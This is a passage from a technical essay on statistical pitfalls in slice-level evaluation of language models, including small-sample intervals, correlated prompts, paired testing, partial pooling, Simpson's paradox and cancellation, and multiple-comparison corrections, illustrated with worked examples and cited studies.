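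If a model gets all 20 prompts right, the observed share is 100%, the estimated standard error is √(1 × 0/20) = 0, and the usual 95% interval shrinks to a single point. If it gets 19 right, the interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results from a 20-question test of how well models use software tools. Splitting a large benchmark into subjects causes the same problem, because each subject's result is based only on the questions in that subject.

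They also simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true scores and counted how often each type of interval contained the true score. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and smaller evaluations did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed marks many times to see how much the average varies, had similar problems. If all 20 marks in a slice are identical, every resample has the same average, so the interval has zero width.

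Two alternatives performed well. The Wilson interval includes every true rate under which the observed score would not be surprising, using the standard error that rate implies. It runs from 76% to 99% for 19 correct answers out of 20, and from 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20. The other alternative, a Bayesian method, starts by treating every rate as equally likely and then updates on the observed marks. Its intervals are usually similar to Wilson's.

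The Bayesian method can also compare two models. For 16 out of 20 against 12 out of 20, it gives a probability of about 90% that the new model is worse. This is compatible with the earlier p-value of 0.30, which is the chance of a gap at least this large in either direction if the models were equal. The 90% depends on assuming beforehand that the two rates are unrelated and could be anything, which makes large differences plausible. A developer who expects most slices to stay the same should be less confident that the new model is worse.

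### Related prompts count for less than their number

These calculations all assume that the prompts are independent. They often aren't, because people build slices from a few sources. Someone who needs 80 medical prompts may write eight cases and reword each of them ten times. If the model fails one version of a case, it will probably fail most of the other nine, so those nine add little information.

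Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect. If each source supplies m prompts, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the scores of prompts from the same source. At ρ = 0 the prompts are effectively independent. At ρ = 1 the factor is m, and each source counts as one prompt. Dividing the number of prompts by the factor gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative.

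*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this formula on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that fills templates of school mathematics problems with different names and numbers. For one small mathematics model, ρ was about 0.74. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to another, compared with 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, but with 10 templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

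At ρ = 0.74, the 80 medical prompts from eight cases give about as much information as 80 / (1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 10, independent prompts. The developer needs more cases, because writing more versions of the same ones barely helps. Qiu calculates that going from five to ten problems per template reduces the typical error by only about 2%.

Other sources of prompts are much less uniform. Qiu also studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, where ρ was typically about 0.04. Forty tasks from two of the projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. Miller found similar variation among reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. Allowing for shared passages increased the standard error by 10% on one test but tripled it on another, DROP, so DROP's 9,622 questions gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent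 ones.

The usual correction estimates the correlation from the evaluation itself, but a slice with few sources provides little data for that estimate. In Qiu's experiments, intervals based on resampling whole templates contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 templates. When all 40 programming tasks came from one project, intervals based on resampling whole projects never contained the true score. Estimating ρ from earlier evaluations and widening the intervals accordingly improved coverage to between 93% and 98% for the mathematics scores. The estimate may not hold for a different model, since ρ also varied among the systems tested on the same programming tasks.

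When the developer compares two models on the same prompts, the relevant correlation is between the changes in score. If the distortion affects every medical case about equally, those changes may be nearly independent, even though some cases are much harder than others. If it affects only questions about drug doses, the changes will cluster by case.

### Giving both models the same prompts

Testing both models on the same prompts and comparing them prompt by prompt also reduces the number of prompts a slice needs. This removes the noise that arises with separate samples, where one model may get more of the hard prompts by chance.

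The standard method for marks of 0 and 1 is McNemar's test, which looks only at prompts where one model succeeds and the other fails. Let b be the share of prompts that only the old model answers acceptably, and c the share that only the new model does. The slice score falls by b − c, and the approximate number of prompts is

n = 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

In the medical example b − c is always 0.20, but the number of disagreements can vary:

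- **The models succeed or fail independently.** Then b is 0.32 and c is 0.12. The developer needs 79 prompts, so pairing brings no benefit.
- **The models often agree.** If b is 0.26 and c is 0.06, the requirement is 55.
- **The new model only gets worse.** If b is 0.20 and c is 0, the requirement is 32.

The last figure is too low for an exact test. When all the changes go the same way, there must be at least six of them for the p-value to fall below 0.05, because the probability that six changes all go the same way by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. The developer needs about 39 prompts to have an 80% chance of seeing at least six changes. This is still half the number needed with separate samples, and both models answer the same prompts.

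The developer can estimate b and c from an earlier evaluation. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, Card and colleagues found that how often two models agreed on one set of questions almost perfectly predicted how often they agreed on another. Two versions of the same model, before and after training, probably agree more often than unrelated models do, so pairing should help most when comparing them. Chandrahas's software for analyzing evaluations can simulate this benefit, but it treats shared difficulty as a single adjustable number and offers the result only as a rough guide.

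### Asking for several answers

Collecting several answers per prompt, which reduces the prediction variance, also lowers the number of prompts needed. In Miller's version of the sample-size formula, each model answers each prompt K times:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²/K) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance across prompts in the true difference between the models, and σ² is the variance from the randomness of a single answer, summed over both models. Suppose that ω² is 0.10 and σ² is 0.20 in the medical slice. These values fit the example if half the variance in the marks comes from differences between prompts and the two models find mostly the same prompts difficult. The developer then needs 59 prompts with one answer per prompt, 28 with five answers, and 24 with ten. Adding more answers per prompt cannot reduce the number below 20, because ω² alone requires that many.

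Using fewer prompts with more answers to each is useful when prompts are scarce and answers are quick to generate. An expert may take an hour to write a realistic medical case, while a model can answer it ten times in a minute. Grading can still take a lot of work, since 24 prompts with ten answers each produce 240 answers per model. The developer also has to average the answers to each prompt before doing the test. Treating the 240 answers as separate prompts would be the same mistake as counting reworded cases as separate prompts.

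Miller advises against lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, just to reduce noise. In one example of a true-or-false test, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every question becomes a certain success or a certain failure. The variance between questions triples, and repeating the questions no longer reduces noise. Lowering the temperature can also hide a distortion. A model that gives bad advice in 30% of its answers to a question may never do so at a temperature of zero, even though its users will encounter that advice regularly.

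### Adding prompts from the slice

Deliberately collecting prompts from the slice reduces the total number needed more than any other step. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives an example of checking an automatic grader on 1,000 items, 20 of which are defective. A proportional sample of 100 contains about two defects, so missing one moves the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. If the developer instead takes 40 items from each of the example's three categories, one miss moves the rate by 2.5 points. Because the example has only 20 real defects, some of the 40 defective items would have to come from elsewhere.

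Moderate oversampling makes the overall score only slightly less precise, provided the results are reweighted to the original mix. With 1,000 random prompts under the new model, the standard error of the overall score is about 1.27 points. If the developer instead uses 80 medical prompts and 920 others and then reweights, the standard error is about 1.30 points, and there are enough medical prompts to detect the 20-point fall. With 500 medical prompts, the standard error rises to 1.75 points, because only 500 prompts remain to represent the other 98% of use.

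The developer has to find or write the extra prompts, and any that don't belong in the slice dilute the measured effect. If a fifth of the supposedly medical prompts are about something else, and the model still answers those well, the apparent fall shrinks from 20 points to 16, and the number of prompts needed rises from 79 to about 120. Invented prompts can also differ from the questions people really ask. A distortion that depends on an anxious tone or a half-remembered drug name may not appear in tidy textbook cases, however many the developer writes.

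### Borrowing information from other slices

When no more prompts are available, a developer can use partial pooling, which draws on results from other slices to make each slice's estimate less noisy. It replaces each slice's own score with a value between that score and the overall average. The fewer prompts a slice has, the closer that value is to the overall average.

One way to do this follows from a model that Bowyer and colleagues use for groups of related questions. It assumes that the true score of each group varies around an overall score θ, and a number d controls how closely the groups resemble one another. If someone knows θ and d, the estimate for a slice with y acceptable answers out of n is

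(y + dθ) / (n + d)

This is the score the slice would have if it contained d extra prompts with average results. Suppose θ is 80% and d is 80, which means the true scores of most slices lie within about nine points of 80%. A slice with 12 acceptable answers out of 20 then gets an estimate of 76 out of 100, or 76%.

Partial pooling improves the estimates for most slices. Among 50 ordinary slices with a true score of 80% and 20 prompts each, one or two will typically score 60% or lower by chance. Partial pooling moves their estimates most of the way back to 80%, so the developer does not investigate problems that do not exist.

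For the distorted medical slice, the same adjustment is harmful. Its true score is 60%, so the estimate of 76% hides four fifths of the fall. The pull weakens with more data, and with 240 acceptable answers out of 400, the estimate is 63%. But a developer normally estimates d from the slices themselves. When a distortion is narrow, almost all the slices behave alike, so d will be large and the pull will be strong.

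A model that allows for occasional extreme slices would pull a clear outlier less toward the average, although with only 20 prompts it would still be hard to tell a distortion from bad luck. A developer who named the medical slice in advance can also report that slice's own result beside the pooled one. For 12 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 39% to 78%, which includes the true 60% and shows how imprecise an estimate from 20 prompts is.

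## When effects in different slices cancel or reverse

More prompts can overcome dilution, but cancellation and Simpson's paradox can persist however large the sample. In cancellation, gains in other slices offset a loss in one, leaving the average unchanged. In Simpson's paradox, a difference has the same sign in every slice but the opposite sign in the pooled data. People often call both Simpson's paradox, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

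### A loss offset by gains elsewhere

Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 80% of prompts of every kind. After training, the share falls to 62% in a slice with 10% of the prompts and rises to 82% everywhere else. The change in the average is

0.10 × (−18) + 0.90 × 2 = −1.8 + 1.8 = 0

The true average is 80% both before and after, so even with a million prompts, any change found by comparing average scores would be a false alarm. By the earlier formula, checking the slice itself takes only about 96 prompts per model from that slice, or about 960 drawn at random from all prompts.

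Giving both models the same prompts doesn't solve the problem, and McNemar's test can't detect it either, because as many prompts got better as got worse. The developer could instead count every mark that changed in either direction. In this example at least 3.6% of marks must change, compared with 1.3% when Kübler and colleagues ran one model twice. But training changes many marks anyway, and the count doesn't show where the losses are.

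Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but near-cancellation is more likely. If a developer trains several versions of a model and discards any whose average score falls, the remaining versions with one badly damaged slice will mostly be ones that improved on other slices.

### A better total from worse parts

In the next example, the new model is worse on both kinds of prompt but has the higher overall score.

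| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | Share of prompts that are easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 50% | 90% | 86.0% |
| New model | 88% | 40% | 98% | 87.0% |

The new model has the higher average because it received fewer hard prompts. With the old model's mix, it would have scored 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 40% = 83.2%, 2.8 points lower than the old model. The easier mix adds 3.8 points, for a net gain of about one point.

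A larger sample makes this mistake more convincing. A one-point gap is well within the noise with 1,000 prompts per model, but with 100,000 the standard error of the difference is about 0.15 points, so the new model's false advantage becomes highly statistically significant.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives a real case from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A larger share of people with confirmed infections died in Italy than in China, yet within every age group the share was higher in China. The entry distinguishes the paradox from an effect that merely differs between groups. In a reversal, the effect has the same direction in every group but the opposite direction in the total.

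### Why the same prompts rule out a reversal

If both models answer the same prompts and each prompt counts equally, the slices have the same weights for both models. Let δᵢ be the change in the mean score within slice i. Subtracting one weighted mean from the other gives

change in S = π₁δ₁ + π₂δ₂ + … + πₖδₖ

The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the right-hand side is a weighted average of the slice effects. An average cannot be lower than its smallest term or higher than its largest, so if every slice got worse, the overall score got worse too. In the example, where the slices lost 2 and 10 points, any shared mix of easy and hard prompts would give an overall loss between 2 and 10 points.

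The proof allows for cancellation, because slice effects with opposite signs can average to zero. It covers only slices defined by the prompt. If slices are defined by the response, for example by its length, two models can have different slice weights even on identical prompts.

Random assignment makes the slice weights equal across groups on average, but not in every experiment. *Beyond Basic A/B testing* (2025) describes a randomized test of two algorithms for choosing ads, with few campaigns and participants. People who seldom bought anything were more common in the group with the new algorithm. The two groups had similar purchase rates overall (p = 0.154), but the new algorithm did better once the analysts compared similar people.

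The proof applies to differences in percentage points, but some leaderboards rate models by odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Suppose two slices have equal weight, and the score falls from 90% to 50% in one and from 50% to 10% in the other. The odds fall ninefold in each slice. The pooled score falls from 70% to 30%, so the pooled odds fall only 5.4-fold, which is the right direction but a smaller effect than in either slice.

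### Two experiments with opposite effects

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three open-weight models to avoid gender stereotypes and then checked them for other kinds of bias. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The questions came from BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark about social stereotypes. In one, parents choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model has to say who is a good teacher. Half of the questions are ambiguous, so the right answer is that nobody can tell, while the rest include enough information to identify the person.

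After training, overall accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models, including attributes that the training had not targeted. But the models got worse at ambiguous questions about physical appearance.

| Model | Ambiguous questions | Questions with enough information | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −11.0 | +25.1 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.3 | +20.3 | +3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −2.4 | +8.8 | +3.2 |

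This is cancellation, although Paraschou and colleagues relate it to Simpson's paradox. Scores rose on one kind of question and fell by less on the other, and each kind made up half of the test both before and after training. One plausible explanation is that training made the models more likely to name a person, which helps only when the question contains the answer.

The overall gain also depends on the benchmark's even split between ambiguous and unambiguous questions. For Llama, the gain would become a loss if more than about 59% of the questions were ambiguous, and real requests may well leave out information more often than that. Averaging over attributes also hid the problem, because average accuracy on ambiguous questions still rose by about 3 to 4 points.

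The statistical tests in this study need rechecking, since one reported p-value is 1.611 and a probability cannot exceed 1. The drops for Mistral and Llama are still large for a set of 788 ambiguous questions. The training and test questions also came from the same benchmark and had similar formats, with two answer choices in training and three in the test, so the experiment can't show how far the effect would carry over to ordinary conversation.

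*The Neighbour's Label* (Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues, 2026) reports opposite effects from leaking information into a test. The task was to predict the next dialogue act, such as asking a question or confirming a booking. The models saw four solved examples before each problem. In one condition, the examples could come from the same conversation as the problem, and they usually included the label of the act just before the one to predict. Copying that label gives the right answer when the speaker continues with the same act and the wrong answer when the speaker changes to another.

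The researchers tested two 7-billion-parameter models on AMI, a collection of meeting transcripts in which 23.2% of acts continue the previous one. With the leaked examples, the probability that the models gave to the correct act on continuations rose by a geometric average of about 13-fold for the first model and 11-fold for the second. On changes of act, it fell to 58% and 42% of its earlier level, respectively. The two effects nearly cancel when weighted by how often each case occurs, so the overall average rose by only about a fifth for the first model and fell by about a tenth for the second.

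Accuracy on AMI rose by only 3.6 and 2.0 points, although the models' behavior had changed a great deal. In the first of two samples, when the act changed, the rate at which Qwen wrongly repeated the previous act rose from 10.2% to 33.6%, and Mistral's rose from 12.4% to 35.3%. This is also cancellation, since the problems and the scoring were the same in both conditions, but it was only partial and did not occur everywhere. On SGD, a set of task-oriented dialogues, Qwen's accuracy hardly changed in either group, and Mistral's losses outweighed a small gain.

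Amini and colleagues created all of these leaks deliberately, and on AMI both models did worse than a rule that always repeats the previous act. Stronger models might copy less. But the experiment shows that an average score can't establish that a test is free of leaks. When the researchers leaked neighboring examples into a simple classifier's training data, its average score fell on two of three datasets.

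### Where the weights differ

Developers can usually avoid a reversal in a fixed benchmark, but much of their evidence comes from sources where each model gets a different mix of prompts.

In live traffic, users and companies decide which system handles which task. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that project maintainers accepted 84.0% of the agents' routine chores but only 55.4% of their performance improvements. An agent that gets a larger share of chores will therefore have a higher overall acceptance rate even if it is no more skilled.

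Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, found a near-reversal in 33,596 code changes submitted by five agents. Maintainers merged 53.8% of the changes that credited a co-author, usually a human, and 79.8% of the others. Yet for four of the five agents, they merged co-authored changes at a higher rate. OpenAI's Codex, which had a high merge rate and rarely credited a co-author, supplied about 94% of the changes without one. If both groups had the same mix of agents as the whole dataset, the merge rate for co-authored changes would be about 8 points higher than for the others, instead of 26 points lower.

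Weights can also shift over time. *Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) describes a marketing test in which software sent more traffic to whichever message was ahead. After eight days it sent nearly everyone to message A, although message B did better on most days. Response rates varied from day to day, and so did each message's share of the traffic. The paper corrects for this by weighting each day's result by that day's total traffic, which gives both messages the same weights. The same error could occur when a company gradually moves users to a new model while the questions they ask are changing.

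On Arena, a public site formerly called Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two models and vote for one. The mix of voters and prompts depends on who visits and what they ask, and some models appear more often than others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that one xAI model took part in 22.0% of a day's comparisons at its peak, while the highest figure for a Meta model was 17.9%. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) notes that the site shows new models especially often after launch, and that models and voters change over time. It reweighted votes to a common mix of difficulty, language, coding and conversation stage, and its estimates stayed within the range of its other checks. Unequal weights are therefore a reason to check for a reversal, though often there won't be one.

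Opposing votes can also cancel in model leaderboards. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) found that roughly 70% of about 89,000 decisive Arena votes were offset by an opposite vote on the same pair of models. They attribute much of this to language groups with conflicting preferences. The 70% figure alone is weak evidence for that, because it would also arise if every group preferred the better model about 65% of the time. Their rankings by language are stronger evidence, because they separated the models much more clearly than rankings from random groups of votes. But some of the language rankings rest on as few as 50 votes for 52 models, and the researchers tested the rankings on the same votes used to build them, so part of the improvement is probably noise.

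If an evaluation discards some answers, two models given the same prompts can be scored on different ones. Suppose both get 900 easy prompts and 100 hard ones, and the new model refuses 82 of the hard ones. If the evaluator leaves out refusals, 98% of the new model's remaining prompts are easy, and it scores 87.0%, as in the worked example, compared with 86.0% for the old model. If refusals count as failures, the new model scores 79.9%.

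A filter can unintentionally leave the two sides of a comparison with different mixes of visitors. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) describes a website test in which the new version was slower. The company filtered out bots by looking for very rapid activity, but the delay made some bots slow enough to pass as people, so more of them remained in the new version's data.

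In the study by Paraschou and colleagues, Mistral gave no usable answer to 105 of the 1,576 questions about physical appearance before training, and to one afterward. The published accuracies exclude these questions. Counting them as wrong would reduce the fall in accuracy on ambiguous questions from 11.0 points to 7.6 and raise the overall gain from 6.5 points to 11.0. The cancellation remains either way, but its size depends on whether unusable answers are counted.

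Preference datasets contain more comparisons from some people than from others. *MixDPO* (2026) measured how strongly a trained model favored the responses that people had chosen, and split the results by education. The preference tended to be weaker for groups with few comparisons, and these groups had little influence on the average when every comparison counted equally. Giving each group equal weight produced a different average. Neither weighting is neutral, especially because feedback datasets can reward opposite features. Two developers who pool the same datasets in different proportions could disagree about whether a feature is popular.

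### Averaging ratios and pooling them

With some metrics, a model's answers affect how much weight each slice gets. Suppose a grader counts the factual claims in all of a model's answers and reports the share that are correct. If a model makes 980 of its 1,000 claims in answers to easy prompts, those prompts get 98% of the weight. The reversal in the worked example can then occur even though both models answered the same prompts and the evaluator discarded nothing.

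The developer can instead calculate the share for each answer and average over answers. This restores equal weights, but an answer with one claim now counts as much as an answer with thirty. If Aᵢ is the number of correct claims in answer i and Bᵢ the number of all its claims, the two versions are

pooled = (A₁ + … + Aₙ) / (B₁ + … + Bₙ)

averaged = (A₁/B₁ + … + Aₙ/Bₙ) / n

*Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studied the gap between a ratio computed over all prompts together and the average of the ratios for each prompt, using earlier language systems. The two always agree if every prompt has the same denominator or the same ratio. Accuracy has no gap because each prompt adds exactly 1 to the denominator.

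Averaging can hide failures even in the Dice coefficient, a measure of how well a system finds rare items. The coefficient is twice the number of correctly flagged items, divided by the number flagged plus the number that should have been flagged. Suppose a detector screens 1,000 answers, 20 of which are dangerous, and flags none. The pooled coefficient is 0/(0 + 20) = 0. The averaged version computes a coefficient for each answer, with a tiny constant added to avoid dividing zero by zero. Each of the 980 harmless answers then gets a perfect score, and the average is about 98%. Yuan and colleagues proved that this average always ranks systems in the same order as accuracy, so it loses the emphasis on rare items that makes the Dice coefficient useful.

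During training, the pooled and averaged scores often moved in different directions. This happened in 59 of 115 steps on one paraphrase recognition task, 46 of 100 on another, and 77 of 195 for a translation metric. A single step changes a model very little, so these counts don't show how much the mismatch affects the final result. Systems trained on the averaged Dice score did end up slightly worse on the paraphrase tasks, and 3.5 points worse at recognizing names, than systems trained with a standard objective.

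### Choosing between the pooled and the sliced figure

When effects cancel, the average correctly describes the overall effect and the slice scores correctly describe its parts, so the developer doesn't have to choose between them. A reversal is harder because one model can look better on the average while another looks better on the slice scores. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, argues that the data alone cannot determine which scores to use. For the same table, the slice scores may be the right ones in one situation and the average in another, depending on the causal relationships behind the data.

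Pearl's back-door criterion gives two conditions for using a property to form slices. Applied to a comparison of models, they are:

- The choice of model must not affect the property.
- Holding the property fixed must remove any link between the choice of model and the result that does not come from the model itself.

Prompt difficulty can meet both conditions. Suppose a company sends most hard prompts to its old model. Difficulty then affects both which model answers and whether the answer is acceptable, but neither model affects the difficulty of its prompts. If nothing else links the choice of model to the results, the company should compare the models within each level of difficulty and average the differences with one set of weights.

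Now suppose that both models answer the same prompts, and that training has made the new model write longer answers.

| | Short answers | Long answers | Share of answers that are long | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70% | 90% | 20% | 74.0% |
| New model | 65% | 88% | 80% | 83.4% |

The new model is worse among both short and long answers, but the pooled figure is right, because users get 94 more acceptable answers per 1,000 prompts. Slicing by length leaves out one of the ways training helped, which was to make short answers less common. It also compares different sets of prompts, and the few that still get short answers from the new model may be unusual.

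A developer should not condition on anything that the model changed, including length, tone, refusals and whether the user leaves a rating. The developer can still study these features as outcomes, for example by comparing the share of all prompts that each model refuses. To find out whether the new answers would be better at the same length, the developer has to separate the effect of length from other effects, which takes further assumptions or a new experiment.

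A property can also be unsuitable for slicing even if it was fixed before the model answered. Suppose enthusiasts choose the newest model, people with demanding work get more bad answers, and either trait can lead someone to buy a subscription. Even if the two traits are unrelated among all users, they are linked among subscribers, because a subscriber who isn't an enthusiast probably has demanding work. Subscribers who use the old model will then tend to ask harder questions, so slicing by subscription creates a bias that the pooled comparison did not have.

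Sometimes the pooled figure and the first set of slices are both wrong. Yu and colleagues initially found that GitHub Copilot's co-authored changes were merged more often than its other changes, by 41.2 percentage points. For another agent, Devin, the gap was 33.5 points. When they compared changes within the same software project, Devin's gap shrank to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. Copilot's was still 36.2 points, but 54.5% of its changes without a co-author were explicit drafts, which maintainers are unlikely to merge. Among changes with more than one commit (a saved set of edits), the gap was 4.8 points and not significant.

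This last comparison included only 38 Copilot changes without a co-author, and its minimum detectable effect was about 22 points, so it can't rule out a moderate benefit. Having a co-author may also affect the number of commits, in which case holding that number fixed would remove some of the effect that Yu and colleagues wanted to measure.

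## False discoveries when an audit tests many slices

Checking slices separately can reveal a loss that the average hides, but it requires more tests. A developer with no particular slice in mind might compare the old and new models by topic, language and prompt length, and then by combinations of these. Each added comparison is another chance for an unlucky sample of prompts to look like a distortion.

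### How false alarms add up

Suppose that training changed nothing and the developer tests 20 separate slices at the usual 5% threshold. Each test has a 95% chance of producing no false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 produce none is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one. For m independent tests with threshold α, the chance of at least one is

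1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

If an audit runs 100 independent tests at a 5% significance level and no slice has a real distortion, the probability of at least one false alarm is 99.4%, and the average number of false alarms is 100 × 0.05 = 5. Statisticians call the probability of at least one false alarm in a set of tests the familywise error rate.

The number of false discoveries to expect depends on how many tests the developer ran, including unreported ones. Five slices with p-values below 0.05 are worrying if the developer tested only those five, but an unchanged model would produce that many on average across 100 tests. For the same reason, Chandrahas corrected for every pair of models in the MMLU comparison, not just for neighbors in the ranking.

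### Why the worst slice looks worse than it is

Searching many slices for the worst one also exaggerates the size of the loss. Suppose ten slices have each lost 10 points, and each measurement is equally likely to show a loss of 5 or 15. The measurements are right on average, but a developer who reports only the worst slice will report a loss of 15 points unless all ten measurements come out at 5, which happens once in 1,024 audits.

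The effect is severe when slices are small. Suppose an audit compares two models on 50 slices, with 20 prompts per model in each slice, and true accuracy falls from 80% to 60% on the medical slice but stays at 80% on the other 49. The standard error of the difference on each unchanged slice is about 12.6 points, and the largest measured fall among those 49 averages about 28 points. The medical slice, with its real fall of 20 points, shows the largest measured fall less than a third of the time. When it does, that measured fall averages about 35 points.

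This bias is often called the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured it on public leaderboards, where the top model's score is partly due to a lucky draw of tasks. They split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. The winner's two scores differed by about 2.4 points on average. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 tasks, they estimated that the leading score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

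The bias, like the standard error, shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks. It also affects the whole ranking. Scores near the top tend to be too high and scores near the bottom too low, so a list of slices sorted by measured change will exaggerate the largest losses and gains.

### Two corrections applied to one list

Suppose a developer tests ten slices and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. Six are below 0.05. The table compares the p-values with the limits from two standard corrections.

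| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.005 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.005 | 0.050 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/10 = 0.005, so only the first two slices pass. The correction keeps the familywise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false alarm, at or below 5%. That chance can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, 10 × 0.005 = 0.05, even if the tests aren't independent.

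Holm's method, which Chandrahas used, gives the same protection and is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here it stops at the third slice, since 0.017 is above 0.05/8, and reports the same two slices.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected fraction of reported findings that are false. For a limit of 5% it works as follows:

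1. Sort the m p-values and give the one at rank k the limit 0.05 × k/m.
2. Find the highest rank whose p-value is at or below its limit.
3. Report that slice and every slice ranked above it in the table.

The highest rank to pass is the fourth, since 0.019 is below 0.020, so the procedure reports four slices. The third is among them even though its p-value of 0.017 is above its own limit of 0.015. The procedure reports all four because ten tests of unchanged slices would produce about 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 p-values below 0.02, which is 5% of the four the developer found.

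The 5% is an average over many audits, so two of these four findings could still be false. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) shows that the two error rates are the same when no slice has changed, since any finding is then false. When some slices have changed, the false discovery rate is lower, so controlling it allows more findings. The false discovery rate suits a developer who will investigate every reported slice and can accept some wasted effort, while the familywise rate suits a public claim that a particular slice got worse.

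### What a correction costs in prompts

A stricter threshold raises z₁ in the sample-size formula. The next table shows how many slice prompts each model needs for an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 80% to 60% after a Bonferroni correction.

| Slices tested | Threshold for each | Slice prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 79 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 134 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 187 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 240 |
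| 10,000 | 0.000005 | 293 |

Testing 1,000 slices triples the requirement from 79 to 240 prompts per slice, and each further tenfold increase in slices adds about 53 more. The formula's normal approximation is rougher at such small significance thresholds, so an exact test may need somewhat more. The total also grows with the number of slices, so if the 1,000 slices don't overlap, each model has to answer 240,000 prompts. A developer who corrects for multiple tests but keeps 79 prompts per slice reduces the power of each test from 80% to about 11%.

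### Slices that overlap

A question in Spanish about a child's medicine belongs to at least three slices, so tests of those slices are not independent and the 64% figure no longer holds. In the extreme case of 20 identical slices, the chance of any false alarm is only 5%, but any false alarm appears in all 20. The average is one false alarm per audit whether the slices are independent or identical.

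Bonferroni remains valid when slices overlap, but it becomes stricter than necessary. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, consider a similar problem on leaderboards, where a company privately tests 27 similar models and submits the best. The proper correction is for 5 to 19 independent attempts rather than 27, depending on how closely the models' scores are correlated. Outsiders can't measure that correlation because the other models are private, but someone auditing slices has all the data needed to measure the correlation between slice results.

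The type of dependence between tests matters for Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, proved that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate under a form of positive dependence, which roughly means that a small p-value in one test makes small ones in the others more likely. Dividing every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m extends this control to any dependence, but with these stricter limits, only the first finding remains among the ten p-values above.

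Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, built an audit around overlapping groups. One part gives error margins that hold for every group at once. It uses the bootstrap, in these steps:

1. Calculate each group's gap from a target, such as the overall average.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the audit data, with replacement, and recalculate every gap.
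3. Record how far each gap moved, scaled for the size of the group, and keep only the largest movement.
4. Repeat several hundred times, and find the value that 95% of the largest movements stay below.

That value sets the margin for every slice. A margin wide enough for the largest movement is wide enough for all the others, so the developer can look at any slice, or choose the worst one, without a further correction. The margin also accounts for overlap, because two slices that share most of their prompts move together, and adding the second hardly changes the largest movement.

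The method can cover infinitely many groups if a simple rule generates them, such as every possible range of prompt length. But very small groups would dominate the maximum, so their margins have to be wider. In the paper's examples, this extra widening starts below a 1% share and nearly triples the margin for a slice with a 0.5% share, which makes narrow distortions harder to detect. The guarantee also holds only for large samples. In one simulation, margins meant to cover all groups 90% of the time did so in 81% of trials with 200 examples and 88% with 1,600.

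Cherian and Candès apply a stricter standard to certifying that a model performs adequately on a group than to flagging a problem there. Because a false certificate could do harm, they control the probability of issuing even one. For flags, they control only the false discovery rate, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

One test of the flagging method used COMPAS, a program that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend, with records of 6,781 people. The audit looked for combinations of race, sex and age in which people who did not reoffend were rated high-risk at least 5 percentage points more often than average. Earlier work had found this problem among African-American defendants. The audit also flagged nearly every group under 25.

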